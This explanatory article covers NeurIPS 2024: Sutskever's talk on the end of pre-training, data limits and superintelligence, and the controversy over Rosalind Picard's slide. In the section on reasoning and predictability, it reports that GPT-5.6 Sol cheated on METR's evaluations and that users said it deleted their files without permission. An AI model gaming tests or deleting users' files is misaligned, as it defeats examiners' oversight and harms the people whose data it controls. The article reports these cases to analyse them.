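# NeurIPS 2024 in Vancouver: Sutskever's talk, the Picard controversy and AI safety research

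## The conference and the state of AI training in December 2024

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is a yearly academic meeting on machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. The 38th meeting ran from 10 to 15 December 2024 in Vancouver, Canada. Two talks on 13 December drew attention well beyond the field. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, predicted that the training method behind ChatGPT would come to an end. Rosalind Picard, a professor at MIT, showed a slide about a Chinese student, and she and the organisers later apologised for it. AI safety researchers also met in Vancouver that week, at workshops and side events.

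The conference dates from 1987, and a non-profit foundation organises it, according to its home page, NeurIPS's *The Thirty-Eighth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2024). NeurIPS's *Fact Sheet* (2024) lists 19,756 registrations for Vancouver, 16,777 of them in person. The 2014 meeting, in Montreal, drew 2,581 people. Because demand in 2024 far exceeded expectations, in late October NeurIPS (2024) limited in-person attendance by replacing first-come, first-served registration with a lottery, while holding places for people with an accepted conference or workshop paper.

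### Papers, workshops, talks and the Test of Time award

Work presented at NeurIPS may have passed a strict review or had almost none, which matters when judging anything from the week.

Refereed papers face the strictest check. Under NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2024), authors submitted anonymously and had a week to answer the first reviews, and NeurIPS published the reviews of accepted papers. The main track received 15,671 submissions and accepted 25.8% of them. A separate track for datasets and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) accepted 460 of 1,820 submissions and gave its best-paper award to PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models.

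Workshops are one-day meetings on a single subject, and in 2024 they filled the closing weekend. *NeurIPS 2024 Call for Post-Conference Workshops* (Han, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes their purpose as informal discussion of "work in progress and future directions". The conference reviews workshop proposals but leaves the review of papers to each workshop's organisers. Salim, Han and colleagues (2024) reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* that they had accepted 56 of 204 proposals. Workshop papers are usually reviewed less thoroughly than main-track papers, and they often describe unfinished work.

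Speakers give invited talks, or keynotes, to the whole conference at the organisers' request, without having to submit a paper. There were seven in 2024, including talks by the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li and Picard.

Sutskever, who was not among the seven, spoke as a winner of the Test of Time award, which goes to a paper from the conference ten years earlier that has shaped the field since. The programme chairs normally pick one paper, but in 2024 they picked two because of the "undeniable influence" of both (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*). *Generative Adversarial Nets*, by Ian Goodfellow and seven colleagues, trained one network to produce artificial samples and another to tell them from real data, so that each improved against the other. It had more than 85,000 citations. The other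 winner, with more than 27,000, was *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), by Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all three then at Google. The award was for the 2014 result and did not cover the forecasts Sutskever added on stage.

### The 2014 translation paper

Neural networks at that time did well on problems whose inputs and outputs have a fixed size, such as sorting images into a set list of categories. In translation, sentence lengths vary, and a nine-word English sentence may need twelve words in French. Sutskever and colleagues handled this with two long short-term memory (LSTM) networks. An LSTM reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running state that can carry information across long gaps.

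The encoder takes in the English sentence word by word. Its final state, a list of 8,000 numbers, then stands for the whole sentence, whether that sentence had five words or fifty. The decoder starts from this list, *v*, and writes the French. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in an 80,000-word vocabulary, given *v* and the French words so far, and it stops when it produces an end-of-sentence marker. The probability of a whole translation *y* of a sentence *x* is the product of these steps:

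p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | v) × p(y₂ | v, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | v, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Training adjusted both networks together to make the correct translations as probable as possible. It used 12 million sentence pairs and took about ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). To translate a new sentence, the system kept only the most probable partial translations at each step, up to a dozen, and extended those.

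Sutskever and colleagues raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6 by feeding in the English words backwards, so that the encoder read "c, b, a" and the decoder wrote the translation of "a, b, c". Reversing the words leaves the average distance between a word and its translation unchanged, but it puts the first English words right beside the first French ones. The researchers' best guess was that training can pick up these short links easily, though they said they lacked a complete explanation.

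These scores are in BLEU, a standard automatic measure of translation quality. BLEU measures what share of the one-word, two-word, three-word and four-word sequences in the machine's output also appear in a human translation of the same sentence. The score is an average of these four shares, with a penalty for output that is too short, and runs from 0 to 100. A good translation can score badly if its wording differs from the human translation.

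The main result was a BLEU score of 34.8, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system, an older type that assembles translations from a large table of short phrases. That score came from pooling the predictions of five networks; a single network scored 30.6. The best entry on the same test scored 37.0. The neural system was handicapped because it replaced any word outside its vocabulary with a placeholder. In one sample sentence, the placeholder replaced the surname of Ulrich Hackenberg, an Audi board member. Even so, this was the first purely neural system to beat a phrase-based one on a large translation task, and its makers had hardly tuned it.

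### The ten-layer argument

Sutskever had a general reason for expecting big networks to work, and he repeated it often in those years. A neural network consists of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. Guerzhoy (2016), in *Overview*, taught the argument to students at the University of Toronto from Sutskever's own slides. With its unstated premise written in as step 4, it runs:

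1. A biological neuron fires at most about 100 times a second.
2. People can do simple perceptual tasks in 0.1 seconds.
3. So the brain does those tasks with at most ten firings in a row.
4. One layer of artificial neurons can do whatever one round of biological firing does.
5. So a big network with ten layers can do anything that a person can do in 0.1 seconds.

The argument is open to attack at step 4. An artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple function. A biological neuron is a living cell, and its firing rate doesn't show how much computing happens inside it between firings. Sutskever acknowledged the problem in a blog post, *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, where he wrote that the conclusion "is not scientific fact", since real neurons might be much more powerful than artificial ones, though they might also be much less so. He still thought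 the conclusion was a plausible hypothesis.

If the objection is right and copying one round of firing takes, say, five artificial layers, the network might need fifty layers rather than ten. The weaker claim that some fairly modest depth is enough for quick tasks would survive. But that claim establishes only that a suitable network exists, not how large each layer must be or whether training would find the right settings. On training, Sutskever relied on experience. He told an interviewer, Beyer, in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, that with a very large, deep network and a lot of data "you will almost necessarily succeed".

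The translation result is consistent with that confidence but does not test the premise about neurons. The LSTMs had four layers, not ten, and applied them again at every word, and no human translator can translate a long sentence in a tenth of a second.

### From translation to pre-training

Sutskever promised in his slides that "success is guaranteed" if the network, the GPU budget and the labelled training set are all large enough. A labelled training set is one in which people have supplied the right answers. For translation, the labels were 12 million French sentences. Few tasks have labels on that scale, and in the same slides he described learning without labels as "still very hard".

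Sutskever and colleagues described their 2014 decoder as essentially a language model with an input sentence attached. A language model is a network that predicts the next word from the words before it. Without the English input sentence, the decoder can be trained on any text, with no translations, because the right answer at each position is the next word.

Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of data. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Later models use pieces, so they can handle rare surnames that earlier models left out. Training changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Each of the 2014 LSTM systems had 384 million of them. Post-training comes afterwards and shapes how the model behaves and reasons, partly through reinforcement learning,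 which rewards good outputs.

Two steps led from the 2014 paper to the GPT models. The first was attention, a technique that lets the decoder look back at every input word instead of relying on one fixed list of numbers for the whole sentence, which loses detail. In 2017 a group at Google built the transformer, a network that relies on attention and trains much faster because it does not have to read words one after another. OpenAI took the second step in 2018, when it dropped the encoder and pre-trained a transformer on ordinary text. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". The first GPT had about 117 million parameters, fewer than the 2014 translation system, but GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion. Belgrave and colleagues credited the 2014 paper with the encoder-decoder design that inspired the attention-based models. That is fair, although the GPT models kept only the decoder.

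Models grew from millions to billions of parameters through scaling, which means increasing the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power together. According to Booth's TIME article *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (2024), researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed in 2017 that more data and computing power brought predictable gains, and OpenAI coined the term "scaling laws" in 2020. The 2020 work covered models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. A 2022 study known as Chinchilla found that the best use of a fourfold increase in computing power is to double both the parameters and the data, as the newsletter article *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* summarized it. This is because the computing needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By the same rule, a hundredfold increase in computing power, about the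 step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, calls for ten times as much text. No theory guaranteed that the pattern would hold beyond the sizes tested.

### The dispute of November 2024

In November 2024 three news organisations reported, within days of each other, that the returns from training larger models were shrinking. The Information wrote that improvement in OpenAI's underlying models appeared to be slowing. Bloomberg then reported, in an article that NDTV republished, that new models from three companies were improving less than hoped. OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, had fallen short on coding questions unlike those in its training, and the company did not consider it as big a step as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5. A new version of Google's Gemini was below internal expectations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor, but by less than expected given its size and cost.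 One cause was a shortage of fresh, high-quality text written by people. Synthetic data, which models or programs produce, had not filled the gap. OpenAI staff found that it made Orion too similar to earlier models.

Nearly all of this came from unnamed employees, but the Reuters article *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) also cited Sutskever by name. He told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had levelled off.

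Few people had done more than Sutskever to bring about scaling. He took his doctorate at Toronto in 2012 with Geoffrey Hinton and then worked with Andrew Ng at Stanford, according to insideHPC's *Deep Learning* (2017). With Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky he built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that turned much of the field towards deep learning in 2012, and the three founded a company that Google bought. He left Google in 2015, at Elon Musk's urging, to co-found OpenAI and become its chief scientist, Fortune (2023) reported. In November 2023 he took part in the OpenAI board's brief removal of the chief executive, Sam Altman. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and in June launched Safe Superintelligence (SSI), whose one stated aim is to safely build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks.

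Sutskever was a credible witness, but he also had a stake in the question. Booth pointed out that his company, SSI, had less money and computing power than its rivals and would gain if making models larger stopped improving them. The people who disagreed with him had interests too. Altman, who needed investors to keep funding larger models, wrote that "there is no wall". Anthropic said it had seen no deviation from the scaling laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more careful on a podcast, where he called the laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, thought the wall he had been predicting since 2022 had arrived.

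Part of this disagreement was only apparent. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next token. They don't measure whether it writes better code, or whether the improvement justifies the cost, so the laws could hold at Anthropic while Orion disappointed the people who tested it at OpenAI.

The evidence that scaling had hit a wall also covered only a short period. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, told Booth that 33 months had passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 was only 19 months old. He estimated that another hundredfold scale-up would need up to a million GPUs, when the largest known cluster had 100,000. On those figures, nobody had yet tried a jump of the size that produced GPT-4, so the November reports could not show that one would fail. The shortage of data was a stronger argument for a wall, because companies could order more chips but were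 already using the easily accessible text. Sevilla's colleague Ege Erdil noted that good data was especially scarce in mathematics and reasoning. He expected scaling to continue, with new ideas needed at each tenfold step.

OpenAI was already offering a model based on one such idea. In September it had released a preview of o1, which has extra post-training and works through a problem in steps before it answers. This uses more inference-time compute, the computing power that a model uses while working on an answer. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is only one game, and it suits the method well, but the result suggested how AI could keep improving even if pre-training stalled. Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways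 from Cerebral Valley* quoted a speaker at an industry event that month who said that both were happening.

Sutskever held a similar view. He told Hu and Tong that the 2010s had been "the age of scaling" and that now "everyone is looking for the next thing". He said SSI was working on an alternative way to scale up pre-training but declined to describe it. About a month later, he collected his award in Vancouver and, as RNZ (2024) reported, told the audience that pre-training "as we know it will unquestionably end".

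## Sutskever's talk on the end of pre-training and on superintelligence

Sutskever looked back on the translation paper after ten years, and began by reviewing his slides from 2014. Some of the ideas had aged badly. The team had put each layer of the network on its own GPU, which made training 3.5 times faster on eight GPUs, but he now called that unwise. He thought the idea that had lasted best was connectionism, which holds that artificial neurons are like biological ones. His ten-layer argument had rested on it. He now extended the idea from quick tasks to nearly everything people do, and argued that belief in it had led to the age of pre-training, but said that this age would end. A machine-made transcript on the Chinese programming site CSDN, *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, covers the whole talk and the questions after it.

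### The data argument

His case was short. With step 3 brought in from a remark he made a little earlier, it runs:

1. Pre-training needs both computing power and data.
2. Computing power keeps growing, through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters.
3. The best learning algorithms need about as many data points as the network has parameters, so larger networks need more data.
4. The data is not growing, because "we have but one internet".
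5. So pre-training as we know it will end.

Sutskever called data "the fossil fuel of AI", a resource that was created once and that the field was now using. CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training* has the same passage, in which he also said that AI had reached "peak data" and "there'll be no more". He added that the existing data would still take the field quite far.

Step 4 is literally false, since people publish new text every day. But the argument needs only the more plausible claim that good new text appears much more slowly than training runs grow. AI also writes a good part of the new text. The Pew Research Center cites a 2026 study by Dolezal and colleagues, based on the Internet Archive, that estimated the AI share of newly published web material at 35%. The fossil-fuel comparison is also misleading because text, unlike oil, can be used more than once.

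### How much text is left

Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to KubeDojo's *The Data Exhaustion Limit*. If Meta used 100 times the computing power to train a successor and raised parameters and tokens by the same factor, each would rise tenfold, and the successor would need 150 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI estimates that there are about 300 trillion "effective" tokens of public human text, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, as Silicon Canals reported. The successor to Llama 3 would use half of the central estimate. Another hundredfold increase in computing would require 1,500 trillion tokens, more than the top of the range. The central estimate allows a twentyfold increase in tokens over Llama 3, and so a 400-fold increase in computing, which is enough for one jump the size of that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but not two.

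That limit depends on how a company splits its computing between parameters and tokens. The largest Llama 3 model at the time had 70 billion parameters, or more than 200 tokens for each one. The Chinchilla result recommends about 20. Meta trained a smallish model for a long time because small models are cheaper to run. A company that followed the Chinchilla ratio could put far more computing into the same text. A common approximation for the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is:

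operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), which Epoch AI revised in 2024, Villalobos and colleagues projected that the stock of data would be about 400 trillion tokens when models exhausted it. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on all of it would have 20 trillion parameters and need about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, the figure the researchers give. That is nearly 8,000 times the formula's result for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

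In 2022 Epoch AI expected high-quality text to run out by 2026. By 2024 it expected public text to run out in two to eight years, as reported in PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out*, with 2028 as the median. Two findings account for most of the change in its forecast, according to Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*. Carefully filtered web pages proved to be good training material, and training repeatedly on the same text helped enough to multiply the effective stock by two to five. The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens therefore counts some text several times, so the amount of distinct text is smaller. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, still gave 2026 to 2032 as a possible period for text to run out, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*.

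Eight months before the Vancouver talk, Llama 3 had been trained on about 5% of the effective stock of text. The text had therefore not run out by the time of the talk, although the best and most accessible of it may already have been in use. "Peak data" is still defensible in the sense of peak oil, where supply stops growing long before it is gone.

### What might replace it

Sutskever named agents, synthetic data and inference-time compute as possible successors to pre-training, and credited all three ideas to other people. He said the least about agents, AI systems that take actions over many steps to pursue a goal, but was sure that something would come of them eventually. He said that working out what synthetic data even means was "a big challenge". He gave OpenAI's o1 as his example of inference-time compute.

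Synthetic data is the most direct answer to the data argument. The objection that a model can't pass on what it hasn't learned applies when its successor trains on everything the model writes, but not when the output is checked first. If a program runs the model's code and keeps only what works, the remaining examples are better than the model's average output, because the check adds information. This method suits programming and mathematics, where results are easy to check, and is less useful in history or law. Synthetic data had an early success in 2023, when Microsoft's small model phi-1 learned to program well from synthetic textbooks and exercises.

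Sutskever himself added a graph of mammals' brain mass against body mass. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope *b* means that brain mass grows as body mass to the power *b*. With a slope of 0.75, for example, a body ten times heavier goes with a brain 5.6 times heavier, while with a slope of 1.5 the brain would be 32 times heavier. Non-human primates lie on much the same line as other mammals, but the hominids, the close relatives of modern humans, follow a line with a different slope. Sutskever concluded that a different kind of scaling had once emerged in biology, and that AI researchers would find one too. He said pre-training was just "the first thing that we figured out how to scale".

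The graph can support the claim that a scaling trend may change, but it doesn't show how to change one, and brain mass is only a rough guide to intelligence. A critical essay, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, calls this kind of theorizing "incredibly simplistic and fanciful". That seems harsh for an illustration Sutskever introduced as something he found cool, but he did offer it as a reason for confidence.

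### Has pre-training ended?

Sutskever's claim that "pre-training as we know it will end" can mean that companies will have to stop relying on ever more web text or, more broadly, that pre-training will stop producing better models, whatever the inputs. The words "as we know it" fit the narrower reading, and so does his argument, which rests on the size of the internet. Much of the later dispute has been about the broader reading.

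Oriol Vinyals, who had stood on stage with Sutskever as a co-author, made the best-known reply. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, he wrote on X that the model had improved partly because of better pre-training, and that the gain over Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen. "No walls in sight", he added. He contrasted this with the belief that scaling was over, which he said the three authors had discussed in their NeurIPS talk, though he dated the talk to 2025 instead of 2024.

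If Vinyals was right about Gemini 3, pre-training was still improving models a year after Sutskever's talk. He worked on the model and had reason to praise it, but it would be odd for Google to keep spending on a stage of training that did nothing. His post did not show that the gain came from more web text. It could equally have come from better algorithms or better-chosen data. Other statements from Google fit the narrower claim that pre-training can still improve models without more web text. Its researchers have pointed to large amounts of video that models have not yet trained on, and described a move into a period of limited data.

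Sutskever gave his own update a week after Gemini 3 appeared, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. When Patel asked what companies were scaling now, Sutskever acknowledged that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pre-training, but said that the data was still "very clearly finite". Once it ran out, companies would need either a different recipe for pre-training or something else, such as reinforcement learning. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thought a new age of research had begun, "just with big computers". Another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, he said, but would not transform everything.

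He also said, based on posts he had seen on Twitter, that companies were by then using more computing for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. He gave the plausible explanation that in pre-training the model can learn from every token in the data, whereas in the simplest form of reinforcement learning it may take thousands of steps on a problem before it gets a single score for all of them. Each attempt therefore uses a lot of computing and teaches the model fairly little. Sutskever expected a value function to help. This part of the system estimates during an attempt how well it is going, as a chess player knows that losing a piece was bad without finishing the game.

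Many listeners took the interview to mean that progress was about to stall. Within days, Sutskever wrote on X that current methods would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to an update to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

AI kept improving after the talk. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 46.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45.5%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. Later models have scored much higher. These scores don't show how much pre-training still contributes, because they measure finished models and companies seldom publish how they divide their computing. But they are strong evidence against the prediction that AI would stop improving, which some may have heard in "pre-training will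 end" but which Sutskever never made. His narrower claim has held up well. Web text alone no longer drives progress, and much of the improvement now comes from reinforcement learning and inference-time compute. The claim that pre-training would stop improving models has little support so far.

### The forecasts about superintelligence

Sutskever ended the talk with superintelligence, which he called "obviously where this field is headed". He wanted to convey how it would differ in kind from the models of 2024, which he found strangely unreliable given their superhuman test scores. He would not say how or when the changes would happen, which makes his forecasts hard to prove wrong, though two years are enough to see the direction in which AI has developed.

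Sutskever described the systems of 2024 as only "very very slightly agentic" and expected later systems to be truly agentic. That has happened in software, where AI agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

Reasoning has also arrived, though people already disagreed at the time of the talk about what should count. An audience member asked whether language models could apply multi-step reasoning to problems unlike their training data. Sutskever replied that the standard for generalisation had risen. When systems used phrase tables, generalising meant handling a sentence that wasn't in the data word for word. By the time of the talk, a model could do well in a mathematics competition and a critic could still suspect that an internet forum had once discussed the same ideas. He said that models do generalise to some degree, though probably not as well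 as people. Models have since proved theorems that had been open for decades, and they could not have found those proofs on a forum.

Another questioner asked whether reasoning would let models notice and correct their own hallucinations, false statements presented as fact. Sutskever thought this was highly plausible and perhaps already happening. A year later, he was still puzzled by models that introduced a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brought back the first when told about the second.

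Of Sutskever's forecasts, the one that AI would "understand things from limited data" has seen the least progress. In the interview he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and goes on to have the better career. He also noted that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution might explain this, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement for millions of years, but it can't easily explain why people also learn mathematics and programming so well, because these are too recent. Sutskever inferred that people have some better general way of learning, and that machines could have it too.

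The one possible obstacle he saw was that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think. This is also the weak point of his old ten-layer argument, and it could mean that copying human-like learning would require much more computation. It is also unclear what counts as learning. A current model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, but its parameters don't change, and what it learned is lost when the conversation ends unless someone stores it.

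Sutskever argued briefly that self-awareness is useful because "ourselves are parts of our own world models". An agent that plans needs to represent its own abilities and position, so in this sense some self-awareness probably comes with agency. But usefulness alone can't settle whether such a system would feel anything, since a program could keep an accurate record of its own state with no experience at all. Sutskever didn't distinguish between self-representation and experience on stage. According to The Decoder, by the time of the interview he expected future AI to be sentient, though whether it will be remains unsettled.

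### Does more reasoning mean less predictability?

Sutskever's most quoted forecast, after the one about pre-training, was that with a reasoning system, "the more it reasons the more unpredictable it becomes". He argued that earlier deep learning was predictable because it copied human intuition, the processing people do in a tenth of a second. Reasoning goes beyond intuition, and he gave the example of the best chess programs, which already surprise the best human players.

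A system plausibly becomes harder to predict as it reasons through more steps. If an observer has a 95% chance of guessing each step correctly, and the steps are independent, the chance of guessing every step in a 50-step chain is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

The chess example also shows what is wrong with the general claim. More reasoning makes a system's steps less predictable, but it makes the outcome more predictable if the observer knows what the system is aiming for. A grandmaster can't predict the program's next move, and anyone who always could would play as well as the program. But the grandmaster can predict with great confidence that the program will win. Similarly, a careful system gives the one right answer to a long multiplication, while a hasty one could give almost anything.

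The objection doesn't resolve Sutskever's worry, because the rules of chess fix the aim, while an AI agent gets its aims from training, and they may not be quite what its makers intended. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter gives two examples from GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that it cheated more than any other public model METR had assessed. Several users also reported that it had deleted their files without permission, though an OpenAI employee said such cases were very rare and came from unsafe configurations. A model that cheats on a test gets a result its examiners didn't want in a way they didn't foresee. Stronger reasoning gives a model more ways to do this but doesn't force it to use them, and OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheats.

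### Rights for AI, and safety

One questioner asked how humanity could create the right incentives to build AI that has the freedoms people have. Sutskever said that people should reflect more on such questions but that he didn't feel confident answering this one, which seemed to him to call for some kind of top-down structure, perhaps a government. The questioner suggested cryptocurrency, and Sutskever said he was not the right person to comment on that. He added that if AIs want only to coexist with people and to have rights, "maybe that will be fine".

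That reply depends on powerful systems wanting nothing worse than coexistence. Ensuring this is a large part of the alignment problem, and Sutskever did not say in Vancouver how to do it. He told the audience that self-aware, unpredictable systems would raise issues very different from the familiar ones, and left these to them as an exercise. The omission is striking for a founder of SSI, although he had little time and was there to accept an award for a translation system.

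He was more forthcoming in the 2025 interview, where he suggested building AI that cares about sentient life in general. He reasoned that this would come more naturally to a sentient system than caring about humans alone. But if AIs are sentient and come to outnumber people, a system that cares equally about all sentient life could give human interests low priority. Sutskever also told Patel that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually and ahead of time, because people find it so hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it. He said this change of mind might affect his company's plans.

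### Safe Superintelligence since the talk

FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) found no model, product, paper or public demonstration in SSI's first 29 months, up to 14 November 2026. The forecasting firm put the chance of one by the end of the year at 5%.

SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 and $2 billion more in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, according to a timeline by FutureSearch. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company in June 2025. SSI turned it down, but its chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta soon afterwards and Sutskever took over the post. Sutskever told Patel that SSI had more computing power for research than one might expect from its budget, because its rivals used so much of theirs to serve customers. Patel replied that OpenAI was thought to spend more on experiments in a year than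 SSI had raised in total.

On 27 July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and a long-term partnership that will increase SSI's computing power about tenfold, using Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems. The investment is reportedly $5 billion (eWeek, *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment*, 2026). "We have research that is worthy of scaling up", Sutskever said in the announcement. This is consistent with his talk, in which he expected the field to find something new to scale and never suggested that scaling was useless.

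Nvidia said it had made the deal after rare access to SSI's research, so an outsider has seen the work and thought it worth backing. But Nvidia also sells chips, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) judged that SSI would probably repay the investment by buying them. The same article, from late August, reported a claim by Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, that a first model would appear within days. The model was rumoured to be able to update its own parameters while reading a document, which would be a step towards the learning from limited data that Sutskever had forecast in Vancouver, but no such model appeared.

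## Rosalind Picard's keynote, the protest and the apologies

Rosalind Picard gave one of the seven invited talks on 13 December, the same day as Sutskever's. She is a professor at the MIT Media Lab and founded affective computing, the study of systems that recognise, interpret and simulate human emotion. In a 1995 paper and a 1997 book, she argued that emotion helps people think and that intelligent machines would need some grasp of it. In one of her examples, a household robot wishes its owner a cheery good morning and gets a mumble back. It sees smoke above the stove and hears a pot slam into the sink. Without understanding a word, it can work out that the morning is going badly and that it should lower its voice and stop chatting.

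The work also has medical uses. Strong emotion and some epileptic seizures make the sweat glands more active, which changes how well the skin conducts electricity. A wristband can measure this change. Picard's team showed that such signals can help detect dangerous seizures, so that a device can call someone to help. In 2013 she co-founded Empatica, a company that makes wearable monitors.

### What the talk was about

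The talk began at 2:30 p.m. Vancouver time, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Rosalind Picard to give invited talk at 2024 NeurIPS conference* (2024). In her abstract, *How to optimize what matters most?* (Picard, 2024), she started from the claim that "anything is optimal given the right criteria" and asked which criteria people should use as they develop AI.

Her opening claim is true almost by definition. For any outcome *a*, however bad, there is a scoring rule that makes it the best one:

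f(x) = 1 if x = a, and f(x) = 0 otherwise

Calling a system optimal is not praise until someone has defended the rule used to score it. Scaling up pre-training makes a model score better at predicting the next token, whether or not that is the right thing to score.

Picard gave a "hint" of her own answer in her abstract, which was that scaling up today's models was unlikely to produce AI that makes the future "truly better" for people. Sutskever thought companies would run out of text to scale with, while Picard questioned whether more scaling would give people what matters to them. The progress of the two years since bears more on his claim than on hers, because test scores measure what models can do, not whether they make anyone's life better.

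By 2024, AI companies were already using people's ratings of answers, or choices between them, to steer models towards preferred behaviour in post-training. A defender of the companies could argue that this human feedback had changed the rule. But a rating records what someone liked at the time, which may not be what is good for them, so Picard's question applies to ratings too. Emotional signals, which she described as one way the brain marks what matters, have a similar weakness. Skin conductance rises with both fear and delight, so it can show that something matters to a person but not whether they want more of it.

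### The slide and the question from the audience

One of Picard's slides was about a student who had misused AI. The fullest account is in *Prof. Rosalind Picard apologizes for comments at the 2024 NeurIPS conference*, published in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Picard said the student was Chinese and had been expelled from a top university, and quoted the student as saying, "Nobody at my school taught us morals or values." A note on the slide read, "Most Chinese who I know are honest and morally upright."

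The researcher Joeran Beel uploaded a photograph of the slide to ChatGPT and published the conversation as *ChatGPT on Rosalind Picard's allegedly racist slide at NeurIPS 2024 keynote* (Beel, 2024). ChatGPT described an AI-generated picture of a classroom, with the note in bright green. According to its description, the student had made a paper's results look better than they were, and text at the bottom of the image expressed Picard's hope that the case was an exception. ChatGPT may have misread the photograph, so these details are less certain than the two quoted sentences, which match The Tech's version.

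During questions, an attendee pointed out that Picard had given no nationality in her other examples and asked why she had given one here. According to The Tech, she replied that the student had said the school was not teaching morals, which meant that the problem "applied to a lot of people there". The attendee asked her to leave out the nationality in future and mentioned "unconscious bias".

Her answer explains why she quoted the student but not why she mentioned the student's nationality. A school that teaches no ethics may well leave its pupils unprepared for university, but she could have made that point by referring only to "a student whose school never taught ethics". It isn't clear whether the student meant an earlier school, presumably in China, or the university that expelled the student, which could have been anywhere. Her answer may also have made matters worse by extending the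 problem from one student to "a lot of people" when the audience knew only their nationality.

### The protest and the organisers' response

Photographs and video of the slide spread on X and other social media. Furong Huang, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wrote that the choice "perpetuates harmful stereotypes about Chinese scholars" and was part of a wider bias against Asians. Jiao Sun of Google DeepMind and Yuandong Tian of Meta also objected to the racial undertones and called singling out a nationality discriminatory, according to CSPaper's forum post *When Bias Slips the Peer Review Net*. Yiran Chen, a professor at Duke University, thought singling out any nationality was inappropriate.

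The organisers first responded on X, writing that NeurIPS "does not condone" the comment and that it "doesn't align with our code of conduct", as quoted in AsAmNews' *MIT professor comments about “Chinese student” draws outrage*. They said they were taking the matter up with the speaker. They also made a statement at the conference's town hall, an open meeting with attendees.

The NeurIPS board and the 2024 organising committee issued a longer written statement, *Our Commitment to Respect, Inclusivity, and Upholding Our Values* (2024), which named Picard and used stronger language. They wrote that her remarks had "needlessly singled out Chinese scholars and perpetuated harmful stereotypes", which was a "direct violation" of the Code of Conduct. They took "full responsibility" for addressing the incident but announced no penalty for her. The finding does not depend on her intent, since a speaker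 can needlessly single out a group without meaning harm.

### Picard's three statements

Picard published her first apology on the Media Lab's website on 14 December, the day after the talk. It now appears below a later statement under the title *NeurIPS: An apology and commitment to moving forward* (Picard, 2024). In the apology, which does not use the word "Chinese", she regretted mentioning the student's nationality, calling it "unnecessary, irrelevant to the point I was making", and said it had caused "unintended negative associations". She said she felt very badly about the distress and welcomed ideas for making amends.

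She conceded more in a separate, undated apology to the conference, *Dr. Rosalind Picard’s Apology to the NeurIPS Community*. She wrote that naming the nationality had been irrelevant and "insensitive to people with that nationality", apologised "unreservedly" for the hurt and took full responsibility. She had also removed the nationality from the slide, as the attendee had asked. But she stood by the rest of the example, writing that her point was "clearly independent of nationality".

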